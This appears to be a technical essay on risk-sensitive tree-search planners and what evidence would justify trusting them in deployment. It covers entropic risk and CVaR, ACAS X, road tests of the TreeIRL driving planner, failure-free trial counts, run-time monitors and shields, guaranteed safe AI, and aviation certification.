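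Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.90. Another gives 0.92 with probability 0.99 and otherwise ends in ruin, with a reward of 0. Its mean reward is about 0.911, so a search that converges to the highest expected value chooses it. Over 100 such independent choices, the risky action yields a total of 91.1 on average instead of 90, but the probability of at least one ruin is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 per cent.

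Sometimes a planner takes the risky action because the problem description omits a consequence of ruin. If ruin also ends all later rewards and the simulator includes this, the risky action gains 0.0108 now but loses 1 per cent of the expected future reward. A planner that maximises expected reward then refuses it once the expected future reward exceeds 1.08. If these two actions are available at every step, a planner that looks three steps ahead refuses the risk, while one that looks only two steps ahead and has no leaf evaluation still takes it. But if the 100 choices concern 100 different patients, one ruin does not reduce the reward from the others, so a planner that maximises the average still takes the risk.

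A *risk measure* replaces the average by a number that gives more weight to bad outcomes. *Entropic risk* does this with an exponential. For a random cost $Z$,

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(Z) = \frac1\beta\ln\mathbb E\bigl[e^{\beta Z}\bigr],$$

where $\beta > 0$ now stands for the degree of risk aversion. As $\beta$ approaches zero this becomes the ordinary mean, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the worst possible cost. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost in the worst share $q$ of cases:

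$$\mathrm{CVaR}(Z) = \frac1q\int_{1-q}^{1}\mathrm{VaR}_u(Z)\,du,$$

where $\mathrm{VaR}_u(Z)$ is the cost that $Z$ stays at or below with probability $u$. The table takes the cost to be 1 minus the reward and converts the results back into rewards.

| Measure | Safe action | Risky action |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.900 | 0.911 |
| Entropic, $\beta = 1$ | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| Entropic, $\beta = 5$ | 0.900 | 0.783 |
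| CVaR, worst 50% | 0.900 | 0.902 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 0.900 | 0.828 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 0.900 | 0.000 |

The preference switches to the safe action at $\beta \approx 1.54$, or at a worst share of 46 per cent, so a designer who picks a mild setting may get the same decision as before.

### Tree search for entropic risk

Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search*, look for the policy with the lowest entropic risk of the total discounted cost over a fixed horizon. They choose this measure because it is the only one, they write, that splits into a Bellman equation:

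$$V_h^*(s) = \min_a \mathrm{ERM}_{\beta\gamma^h}\bigl(c_h(s,a) + \gamma V_{h+1}^*(s')\bigr).$$

The exponential of a sum is a product, so the planner can deal with each step separately.

The search replaces each average cost with an entropic estimate, subtracts the polynomial bonus of Shah and colleagues, and picks the action with the lowest result. Santos and colleagues prove that the estimate at the root converges to the optimal entropic risk and has a polynomial tail. They assume discrete states and actions, bounded costs and a unique best action. They allow the cost distributions at inner nodes to change during the search, as long as the estimates there still have a polynomial tail.

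The proof has to differ from the one for averages because entropic risks combine differently. In ordinary tree search, a node's average is the visit-weighted mean of its actions' averages, but its entropic risk is generally not the weighted mean of its actions' risks. For example, if half the visits go to an action that always costs 0 and half to one that always costs 1, the weighted mean of the two risks is 0.5, but at $\beta = 5$ the entropic risk of all the costs together is 0.86. Santos and colleagues prove that both the weighted mean and the entropic risk of all the costs converge, and the two approach each other as the search concentrates on the best action.

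For a single bandit with costs between $-R$ and $R$, the error of the weighted mean is of order

$$e^{2\beta R}\,n^{-1/2}.$$

If the range of costs has width 1, so that $R = 1/2$, and $\beta = 5$, the first factor is 148 and the number of simulations needed for a given error bound rises by a factor of about 22,000. In a tree, $R$ has to cover the total cost from a node onwards, so five undiscounted steps with costs in this range raise the first factor to about $7\times10^{10}$. The constants for the tails also follow the same recursion as in the risk-neutral proof, so the number of simulations needed increases further with depth.

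Discounting makes the planner less cautious about the distant future, because the Bellman equation uses risk aversion $\beta\gamma^h$ at step $h$. With $\beta = 5$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, it plans to take the safe 0.90 if the choice comes within the next 22 steps, and the gamble if it comes later. A planner that starts afresh at every step would therefore plan to gamble on a distant choice but take the safe action when it got there.

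The experiments are illustrative. One uses a bin-packing problem in which the number of states grows exponentially with episode length. They show that changing $\beta$ trades expected cost against protection from bad outcomes.

### Tree search with a limit on tail risk

Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, keep the expected reward as the objective and add a constraint: the CVaR of the total cost must not exceed a budget $\tau$. Their algorithm, CVaR-MCTS, gives each node a penalty weight $\lambda$, which rises while the estimated tail risk is over the remaining budget. With one constraint and the constants from the proofs, it chooses the action with the highest

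$$\hat Q + \sqrt2\,w - \lambda\bigl(\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}} + \sqrt2\,w - B\bigr), \qquad w = \sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{1+N(s,a)}},$$

where $\hat Q$ is the average reward and $B$ the remaining budget.

Under the safety theorem, if a node's estimated CVaR is within the budget and the node has had at least $4\ln(2/\delta)/(q^2\varepsilon^2)$ visits, its true CVaR exceeds the budget by at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 95 per cent confidence, that requires about 148,000 visits for the worst 10 per cent of outcomes ($q = 0.1$) and about 15 million for the worst 1 per cent ($q = 0.01$). The result is sound for a fixed plan with independent simulations and costs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a sharper inequality needs only an eighth as many visits. During a search, however, the plan below a node keeps changing, and the proof does not allow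 for that.

A second theorem limits the regret in expected reward, relative to the best plan within the budget, to order $\sqrt{T\ln T}$ after $T$ simulations. Zhang and colleagues cite neither Kocsis and Szepesvari's faulty 2006 analysis of logarithmic UCT nor Shah and colleagues, but their proof assumes more than the 2006 proof did. It applies Hoeffding's inequality at every inner node, as if the payoffs there were independent draws whose mean is already the value under optimal play. Kocsis and Szepesvari tried to derive concentration for drifting payoffs.

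The regret proof has two further gaps, which would remain even with stationary payoffs:

- It defines the best action at a node as the one with the highest expected reward, whether or not that action respects the budget. It then bounds the difference in tail risk between two actions by estimation error alone, which is valid only if both are equally risky. In the ruin example, the argument would show that the search rarely picks the safe action.
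- The two exploration terms in the index add up to $\sqrt2(1-\lambda)w$. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 1, the bonus turns into a penalty on actions that the search has seldom tried, and an action with an unlucky start may never get another chance.

The regret guarantee is therefore unproved for the algorithm as described.

A variant, W-MCTS, adds a safety margin to the estimated CVaR to allow for all distributions within a Wasserstein distance of $\varepsilon_0/\sqrt{N(s)}$ from the observed one. The W-MCTS safety theorem holds with probability at least $1 - 2/T^2 - 2e^{-2\varepsilon_0^2}$. With $\varepsilon_0 = 1$, this guaranteed probability stays below 73 per cent however long the search runs, and raising it to 95 per cent requires $\varepsilon_0$ of about 1.36. The margin can cover sampling error, but it shrinks to zero as visits accumulate, so unlike a robust MDP with a fixed ambiguity set,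 it gives no lasting protection against a wrong simulator.

Zhang and colleagues tested both algorithms on a grid with hazardous cells, where they brought the CVaR of the worst 10 per cent below the budget within 2,000 episodes, and ordinary tree search never did. They then ran seven methods on four simulated traffic problems, 30 times each. These are the highway results:

| Method | Mean reward | CVaR, worst 10% |
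|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree search | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Risk-averse tree search | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| CVaR-MCTS | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| W-MCTS | 0.84 | 0.24 |

The ranking is clear but hard to interpret. A constraint cannot raise the highest attainable reward, so a planner that ignores risk should not earn half as much as one that limits it, unless its search is far from converged. The penalty may have steered the search away from crashes, which also reduce reward. In these problems, unlike the ruin example, improving the average does not conflict with improving the tail. The budget also does not distinguish the methods. It is 0.2 per step over 20 steps, or 4 in total. All seven methods meet it if the reported CVaRs are totals, and none does if they are averages per step.

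### Disasters the simulator rarely produces

Until a simulation ends in ruin, every risk measure values the gamble at 0.92. If the probability of ruin is 1 per cent, there is a 37 per cent chance that 100 tries include no ruin. Risk aversion can only change the weight of bad outcomes that the search has already sampled.

For an event with probability 1 in 10,000, the average wait is 10,000 draws. Seeing it at least once with 95 per cent probability takes

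$$\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999} \approx 30{,}000$$

draws, and estimating its probability to within 10 per cent of its value takes about 3.8 million. These are draws of the one action that can cause the event. If only one simulation in 1,000 reaches that action, a single sighting takes about 30 million simulations.

The risk measures also need more extreme settings to reflect such an event. If the gamble ends in ruin once in 10,000 times, the safe action has the lower entropic risk only when $\beta$ is above about 8.1. For costs in a range of width 1, the factor $e^{2\beta R}$ in the error bound is then about 3,400, which multiplies the number of simulations the bound requires by more than ten million. CVaR over the worst 10 per cent barely changes, because a cost of 1 with probability 0.0001 adds at most 0.001 to it.

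Even with unlimited simulations, a planner learns only the simulator's probability of ruin. Suppose the true probability is 1 per cent but the simulator uses 0.1 per cent. With $\beta = 5$, the planner values the gamble at 0.901 and chooses it over the certain 0.900. With the true probability, the same measure would value the gamble at 0.783. Data on rare events are scarce in the real world too, so the simulator is most likely to be wrong about the outcomes on which a risk-averse planner's choice depends.

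## What further evidence would justify trusting a deployed planner?

Trusting a deployed planner requires evidence about the running program, the simulator, the objective and the operating conditions, because a convergence proof covers only the algorithm. The proof does show that the search won't settle permanently on a wrong value, which no finite number of tests can show. Cömer and colleagues call their result powerful for safety-critical domains, and in the same paper they write that "rigorous testing and validation remain essential".

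| Link | What can go wrong | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | The search converges to a wrong value | A proof whose conditions hold for the problem |
| Running program | Tuned bonus, time limit or parallel search departs from the proof | Tests of the actual program on problems with known solutions |
| Leaf evaluation | A neural network misjudges some states | A deliberate search for states it misjudges |
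| Simulator | Wrong probabilities or missing outcomes | Comparison with data from the real system |
| Objective | The best plan is unacceptable | Safety measures separate from the reward |
| Operating conditions | The system meets situations its designers left out | Field trials and monitoring after release |

The proofs assume that each simulation ends before the next begins, but planners commonly run simulations in parallel. If eight processors start together, they use the same statistics and would all choose the same path. Programs usually prevent this by counting unfinished simulations as temporary losses, which changes the averages that the proofs rely on. Comparing the planner's results with an exact solution, under the time limit it will have in deployment, includes the effects of such changes without requiring a new theorem.

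### ACAS X, a planner without search error

ACAS X warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision and recommends a manoeuvre, such as descending at 1,500 feet per minute. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), the system's designers formulated the choice of manoeuvre as an MDP. For vertical manoeuvres, the state consists of the relative altitude, both vertical speeds, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. In this model, the other aircraft accelerates at random, and the pilot responds after a random delay. A collision carries a large penalty, while issuing, strengthening or reversing advice carries a smaller one.

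For ACAS X, dynamic programming solves the Bellman equation backwards from the moment of collision and stores the value of every action in a table, which the aircraft uses in flight. A tree search on the same MDP would approach these values as the number of simulations grows without limit. A convergence proof could therefore guarantee, at best, the values that the designers of ACAS X already had.

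They had the best policy for a simplified problem, and none of the steps used to apply it in flight preserves that optimality. The table covers a grid of states, and the aircraft interpolates between them. Because the sensors are noisy, it averages the table's values over the states it might be in, as if all uncertainty would disappear after the next step. It also adds penalties that the MDP leaves out, for example to prevent descents close to the ground. With several intruders, it looks up each one separately and picks the action whose lowest value across the intruders is highest.

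Engineers also had to revise the objective. They spent 15 months alternating between simulated tests and changes to the logic, so each table was optimal only for the objective used that month. An optimal policy can also look odd. In a simplified version with three actions, the best policy gives no advice when a collision is imminent and neither climbing nor descending can prevent it, because the objective penalizes any advice and advice no longer helps.

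Engineers tested the table with a different model from the one used to build it. They fitted statistical models of encounters to nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States. They then simulated encounters and counted near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The main safety measure, the risk ratio, is the probability of such an event with the system divided by the probability without it. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a complementary method, which used reinforcement learning to find the most likely ways for prototypes of ACAS X to fail.

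Formal checks also depend on their model, so a check that shares the planner's assumptions cannot reveal that they are wrong. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou analysed a similar MDP with a probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates the exact probability of an event in a model. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) criticises that analysis for replacing continuous motion with a grid and for assuming that the intruder moves in a random walk.

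In flight tests of 279 scripted encounters, the team also identified several performance issues, collected pilots' objections to the alerts and corrected its simulation tools. A nine-month evaluation in ordinary flights across the United States then led to changes in the traffic alerts and in the software that tracks other aircraft. The table's optimality was irrelevant to both changes, because tracking happens before the lookup and the objective did not include pilots' reactions.

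Accidents involving the older system, TCAS, show why separate evidence about operating conditions is needed. At Überlingen in 2002, one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS, and their aircraft collided with another. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, although TCAS performed as intended. Katz and colleagues see that accident as a reason to extend collision avoidance to helicopters, which a new version of ACAS X will do.

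### Tree search on the roads of Las Vegas

In *TreeIRL*, Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) report what they believe is the first use of Monte Carlo tree search to drive a car on public roads. The search, developed at the self-driving company Motional, controls only the car's speed along its lane. It chooses among five rates of change of acceleration for every half-second of simulated time. The program looks eight seconds ahead, which allows $5^{16}$, or about 150 billion, possible sequences, and it runs 400 simulations.

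Its design departs from the convergence theorem in several ways. Its exploration bonus comes from AlphaGo and belongs to a family of rules the theorem does not cover. Transitions are deterministic, and the other vehicles follow their most likely predicted paths whatever the car does. A neural network trained on 1,360 hours of expert driving makes the final choice, picking the most human-like of 100 candidate trajectories from the search, so even a perfect bound on the search's simple regret would not apply to what the car does.

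Most of these choices save time. Evaluating leaves with a learned policy took 912 milliseconds per decision, but the car had at most 100. Using a simple car-following formula instead took 10. Performance in simulation levelled off at around 400 simulations, but Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that most searches of this kind need more iterations to converge than a car can run.

The study compared TreeIRL with the tree search alone and with DriveIRL, which scores trajectories from a fixed menu. DriveIRL-Safe adds a filter that removes trajectories likely to end in a collision. A safety driver was ready to take over at any time.

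| Planner | Miles driven | Safety takeovers | Miles per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL | 64 | 45 | 1.4 |
| DriveIRL-Safe | 88 | 13 | 6.8 |
| Tree search alone | 116 | 15 | 7.7 |
| TreeIRL | 268 | 15 | 17.9 |

TreeIRL drove about 12 times as far per takeover as DriveIRL. The paper claims an improvement of roughly two orders of magnitude, but that figure fits only one category, failures to keep a safe distance from the car ahead. TreeIRL drove 2.3 times as far per takeover as tree search alone, with a 95 per cent interval from about 1.1 to 4.7 if takeovers are independent. It still needed one takeover every 18 miles, which is far too many for a car without a driver, although replays showed that a substantial number of the takeovers were not needed to prevent a collision.

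Simulation predicted these road results poorly. In 717 simulated drives, front collisions averaged 0.03 per drive for TreeIRL and 0.05 for DriveIRL, a much smaller difference than on the road. DriveIRL also tapped the brakes less often than TreeIRL in simulation, but more than twice as often on the road. Tomov and colleagues attribute this partly to the sudden braking during takeovers.

The tree-search car tapped its brakes every 0.6 miles when it used Lab2Car, a program that turns a plan into a path the car can follow, and every 1.5 miles when it used a faster program. Lab2Car runs more slowly than the search, and Tomov and colleagues suspect that the search kept issuing braking commands before Lab2Car had carried out the earlier ones. The search planned as if the car had already braked, so the commands would have added up to a sudden stop.

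Testing in stages limits the harm from such surprises. *Lab2Car* (2024) tested planners in simulation and then on a private track, and kept one off public roads because of its results on the track.

### How many failure-free trials are enough?

A statistical test of the finished system needs no assumptions about the search. Suppose the system fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial. It then passes $n$ trials without failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. To support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence, that probability must be at most 5 per cent when $p = 0.001$:

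$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995.$$

The same claim needs about 4,700 trials if one failure occurs and about 6,300 if two occur. The formula does not depend on the depth of the tree, the gap or the exploration constants, whereas the theorem's bound for a small tree required more simulations than any computer could run.

Good systems can also fail this test. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74 per cent. Developers therefore need either a system much more reliable than the claim requires or a longer test that allows some failures.

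As a rule of thumb, $n$ trials without failure support, at 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate below about $3/n$. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) write in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a million safe miles suggest a failure rate probably below one in a million miles. Supporting that rate at 95 per cent confidence would take about three million miles without failure. TreeIRL had no takeovers for sudden cut-ins in 268 miles, which supports a rate below about one in 90 miles. Even if all 279 scripted encounters for ACAS X had gone perfectly, they would have supported only a failure rate below about 1.1 per cent. Katz and colleagues explain that such flights are meant to improve the system and check the simulation tools, not to demonstrate the system's safety.

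The calculation also depends on how the developers choose the trials:

- The trials must resemble actual use. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them.
- Repeating one scenario with new random numbers measures the failure rate in that scenario only.
- A change to the program after a failure starts the count again, unless the developers can show that the earlier results still apply.

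An adversary breaks the link between trials and use altogether, as in the attacks on superhuman Go programs.

### Monitors, fallback controllers and shields

A *run-time monitor* checks a system while it operates and switches to a simpler controller when something is wrong. In the *black-box simplex* design, the monitor checks whether the simpler controller could still bring the system to safety after the planner's action, rather than whether the action is good. Nora Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, points out that this check has to look only a couple of steps ahead, however far ahead the planner looks.

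For example, suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second towards an obstacle 40 metres away, and its fallback controller can brake at 5 m/s². The planner proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second. The car would cover 7.75 metres, reach 16 m/s and then need 25.6 metres to stop. The total is about 33.4 metres, which is less than 40, so the monitor allows the action. At the next step, 32.25 metres remain and the planner proposes the same acceleration again. The car would now cover 8.25 metres and need another 28.9 metres to stop, a total of about 37.2 metres. That exceeds the remaining distance, so the monitor rejects the proposal and the fallback controller stops the car in 25.6 metres.

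The argument holds however many simulations the planner runs and whatever bonus it uses. It depends on the measured distance, the obstacle staying where it is and how hard the car can brake. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², stopping from 16 m/s takes 42.7 metres, so the fallback comes too late. Evidence about brakes and sensors is much easier to collect than evidence about every decision a planner makes.

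A *shield* removes dangerous actions before the planner chooses. For an MDP, a model checker can calculate the lowest achievable probability of an accident within $k$ steps of taking action $a$:

$$p_k(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} p_{k-1}(s',a'),$$

where the probability is 1 for accident states and 0 for other states once no steps remain. The shield blocks every action whose probability exceeds a chosen limit. If all actions exceed it, the system needs another rule, such as taking the least dangerous one.

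Unlike a search, this calculation includes every outcome in the model, however rare. A gamble that ends in ruin once in 10,000 times may look safe after a thousand simulations, but a shield with a limit of 1 in 100,000 blocks it. If the model gives the wrong probability, the risk the shield calculates is also wrong. The exact calculation also becomes impractical when there are many states, which is often the reason for using tree search. A designer can then calculate the shield from a smaller model that contains only what matters for safety, such as positions and speeds.

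Filters can make a system safer but less useful. On 134 difficult simulated cut-ins, DriveIRL averaged 0.34 collisions per drive without a filter and 0.16 with one. But the filtered version was less comfortable, and on the road, testers reported that it drove too slowly once every 2.8 miles, compared with once every 5.9 miles without the filter. A shield limits only the risk of each decision, so the total risk still grows with the number of decisions.

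### Guarantees built on world models

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in powerful AI systems, because testers may miss failures that an adversary or a new situation later exposes. They propose *guaranteed safe AI*, which has three parts. A *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines acceptable effects, and a *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the model, or bounds how reliably it does. For a planner, the world model could be a set of MDPs, and the specification could limit the probability of a collision.

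"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof that people can read and check. A verifier that would cover every possible input if it ran forever is at level 6. Strong guarantees start at level 8, which requires a bound on what remains unchecked after a finite time.

A convergence theorem for tree search does not fit neatly on this scale, because the search looks for a good plan rather than verifying one. Under the definition of guaranteed safe AI, a proof that a system converges towards meeting its specification does count. UCT's theorem could count as such a proof only if the best plan for the reward also met the safety specification, and a plan that maximises average reward may occasionally lead to disaster.

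Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that some proposed guarantees about biology would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write formally verified software, but does not think it can replace work on AI safety.

Ammann replies that a model can be sound without being exact. For example, it may state only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, and a proof that relies only on this bound is valid for every temperature below it. Planning with robust MDPs applies the same idea to a set of transition probabilities. It is hard to find a set wide enough to include the true probabilities and narrow enough to allow useful actions. If a car's model allows for any pedestrian jumping into the road at any moment, the only provably safe speed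 may be zero. Physical limits on acceleration make the problem easier for aircraft.

The safety proof holds only if the world model is right, and a monitor checks for signs that it is wrong. A critical comment under Ammann's post calls monitors an excellent idea, but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That would be true if the guarantee were unconditional. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step, a plan proved safe for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this lower bound is about 90 per cent after 100 steps and 37 per cent after 1,000.

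The two sides disagree less about where the approach could work. Ammann considers it suitable for areas with solid scientific understanding, such as electrical grids, but not for chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. The critical comment also describes it as suitable for well-understood, closed domains, but objects that advocates stress its urgency for AI systems that operate far outside such domains.

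A working demonstration would be the best answer to the critics. A programme at the British research agency ARIA set out to provide one by deploying AI in physical systems with quantitative safety guarantees. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists cybersecurity as the main focus of that part of the programme. ARIA had already stopped a separate machine-learning track because Dalrymple, who led the programme, expected ordinary progress in AI to supply many of the capabilities the programme needed (ARIA, 2025). The change of focus makes an early demonstration from this programme less likely, but neither decision shows that guarantees for physical systems are impossible.

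### Assurance cases and certification

An *assurance case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one, and states the assumptions. Suppose a warehouse robot's planner proposes a dangerous movement at most once in 1,000 decisions, and its monitor misses at most one in 100 of these. If the failures are independent, a dangerous movement gets through at most once in 100,000 decisions. If the planner and the monitor use the same camera, one dirty lens can make both fail, so multiplying the two rates is wrong.

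In this argument, about 3,000 failure-free trials could support a claim about the planner's failure rate without a proof of convergence, since the trials include whatever errors the search makes. A proof would support the narrower claim that the search algorithm has no permanent bias when the proof's conditions hold. That is useful for explaining good test results and choosing between algorithms, but it does not show that a new version with twice as many simulations is safer, because a longer search can also exploit errors in the simulator more thoroughly.

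Certification in aviation also relies mainly on demonstrated performance. For collision avoidance, the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE publish requirements for the system's goals, operating environment, performance and tests. The requirements for ACAS X include program code, which reduces the risk that a manufacturer's version differs from the tested one. RTCA accepted the system in September 2018. Aviation authorities then approve the equipment, its installation in each type of aircraft, and the procedures for pilots and controllers. TCAS was approved through this process with hand-written rules and no claim to optimality, so approval does not require a proof of optimal planning.

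The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 uses safety integrity levels, which require more rigorous development where a failure would be more dangerous. A convergence proof does not lower the level, because it does not change how much harm a failure would do.

A tree search that runs during operation is harder to certify than a table such as the one in ACAS X. Everyone can inspect and test the same table, but a search can give different answers depending on its random numbers and the time available. A developer can make the search's decisions reproducible by fixing the number of simulations and recording the random numbers. Neural networks make certification harder still, and Katz and colleagues expect that certifying them will require new procedures that consider the whole system around them.

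Evidence collection continues after approval. Whenever TCAS or ACAS X recommends a manoeuvre, it broadcasts the recommendation and information about the other aircraft. Researchers, operators and regulators use records of these broadcasts to find faults and change the system, its procedures or pilots' training. TCAS records helped the designers of ACAS X greatly reduce unwanted alerts.
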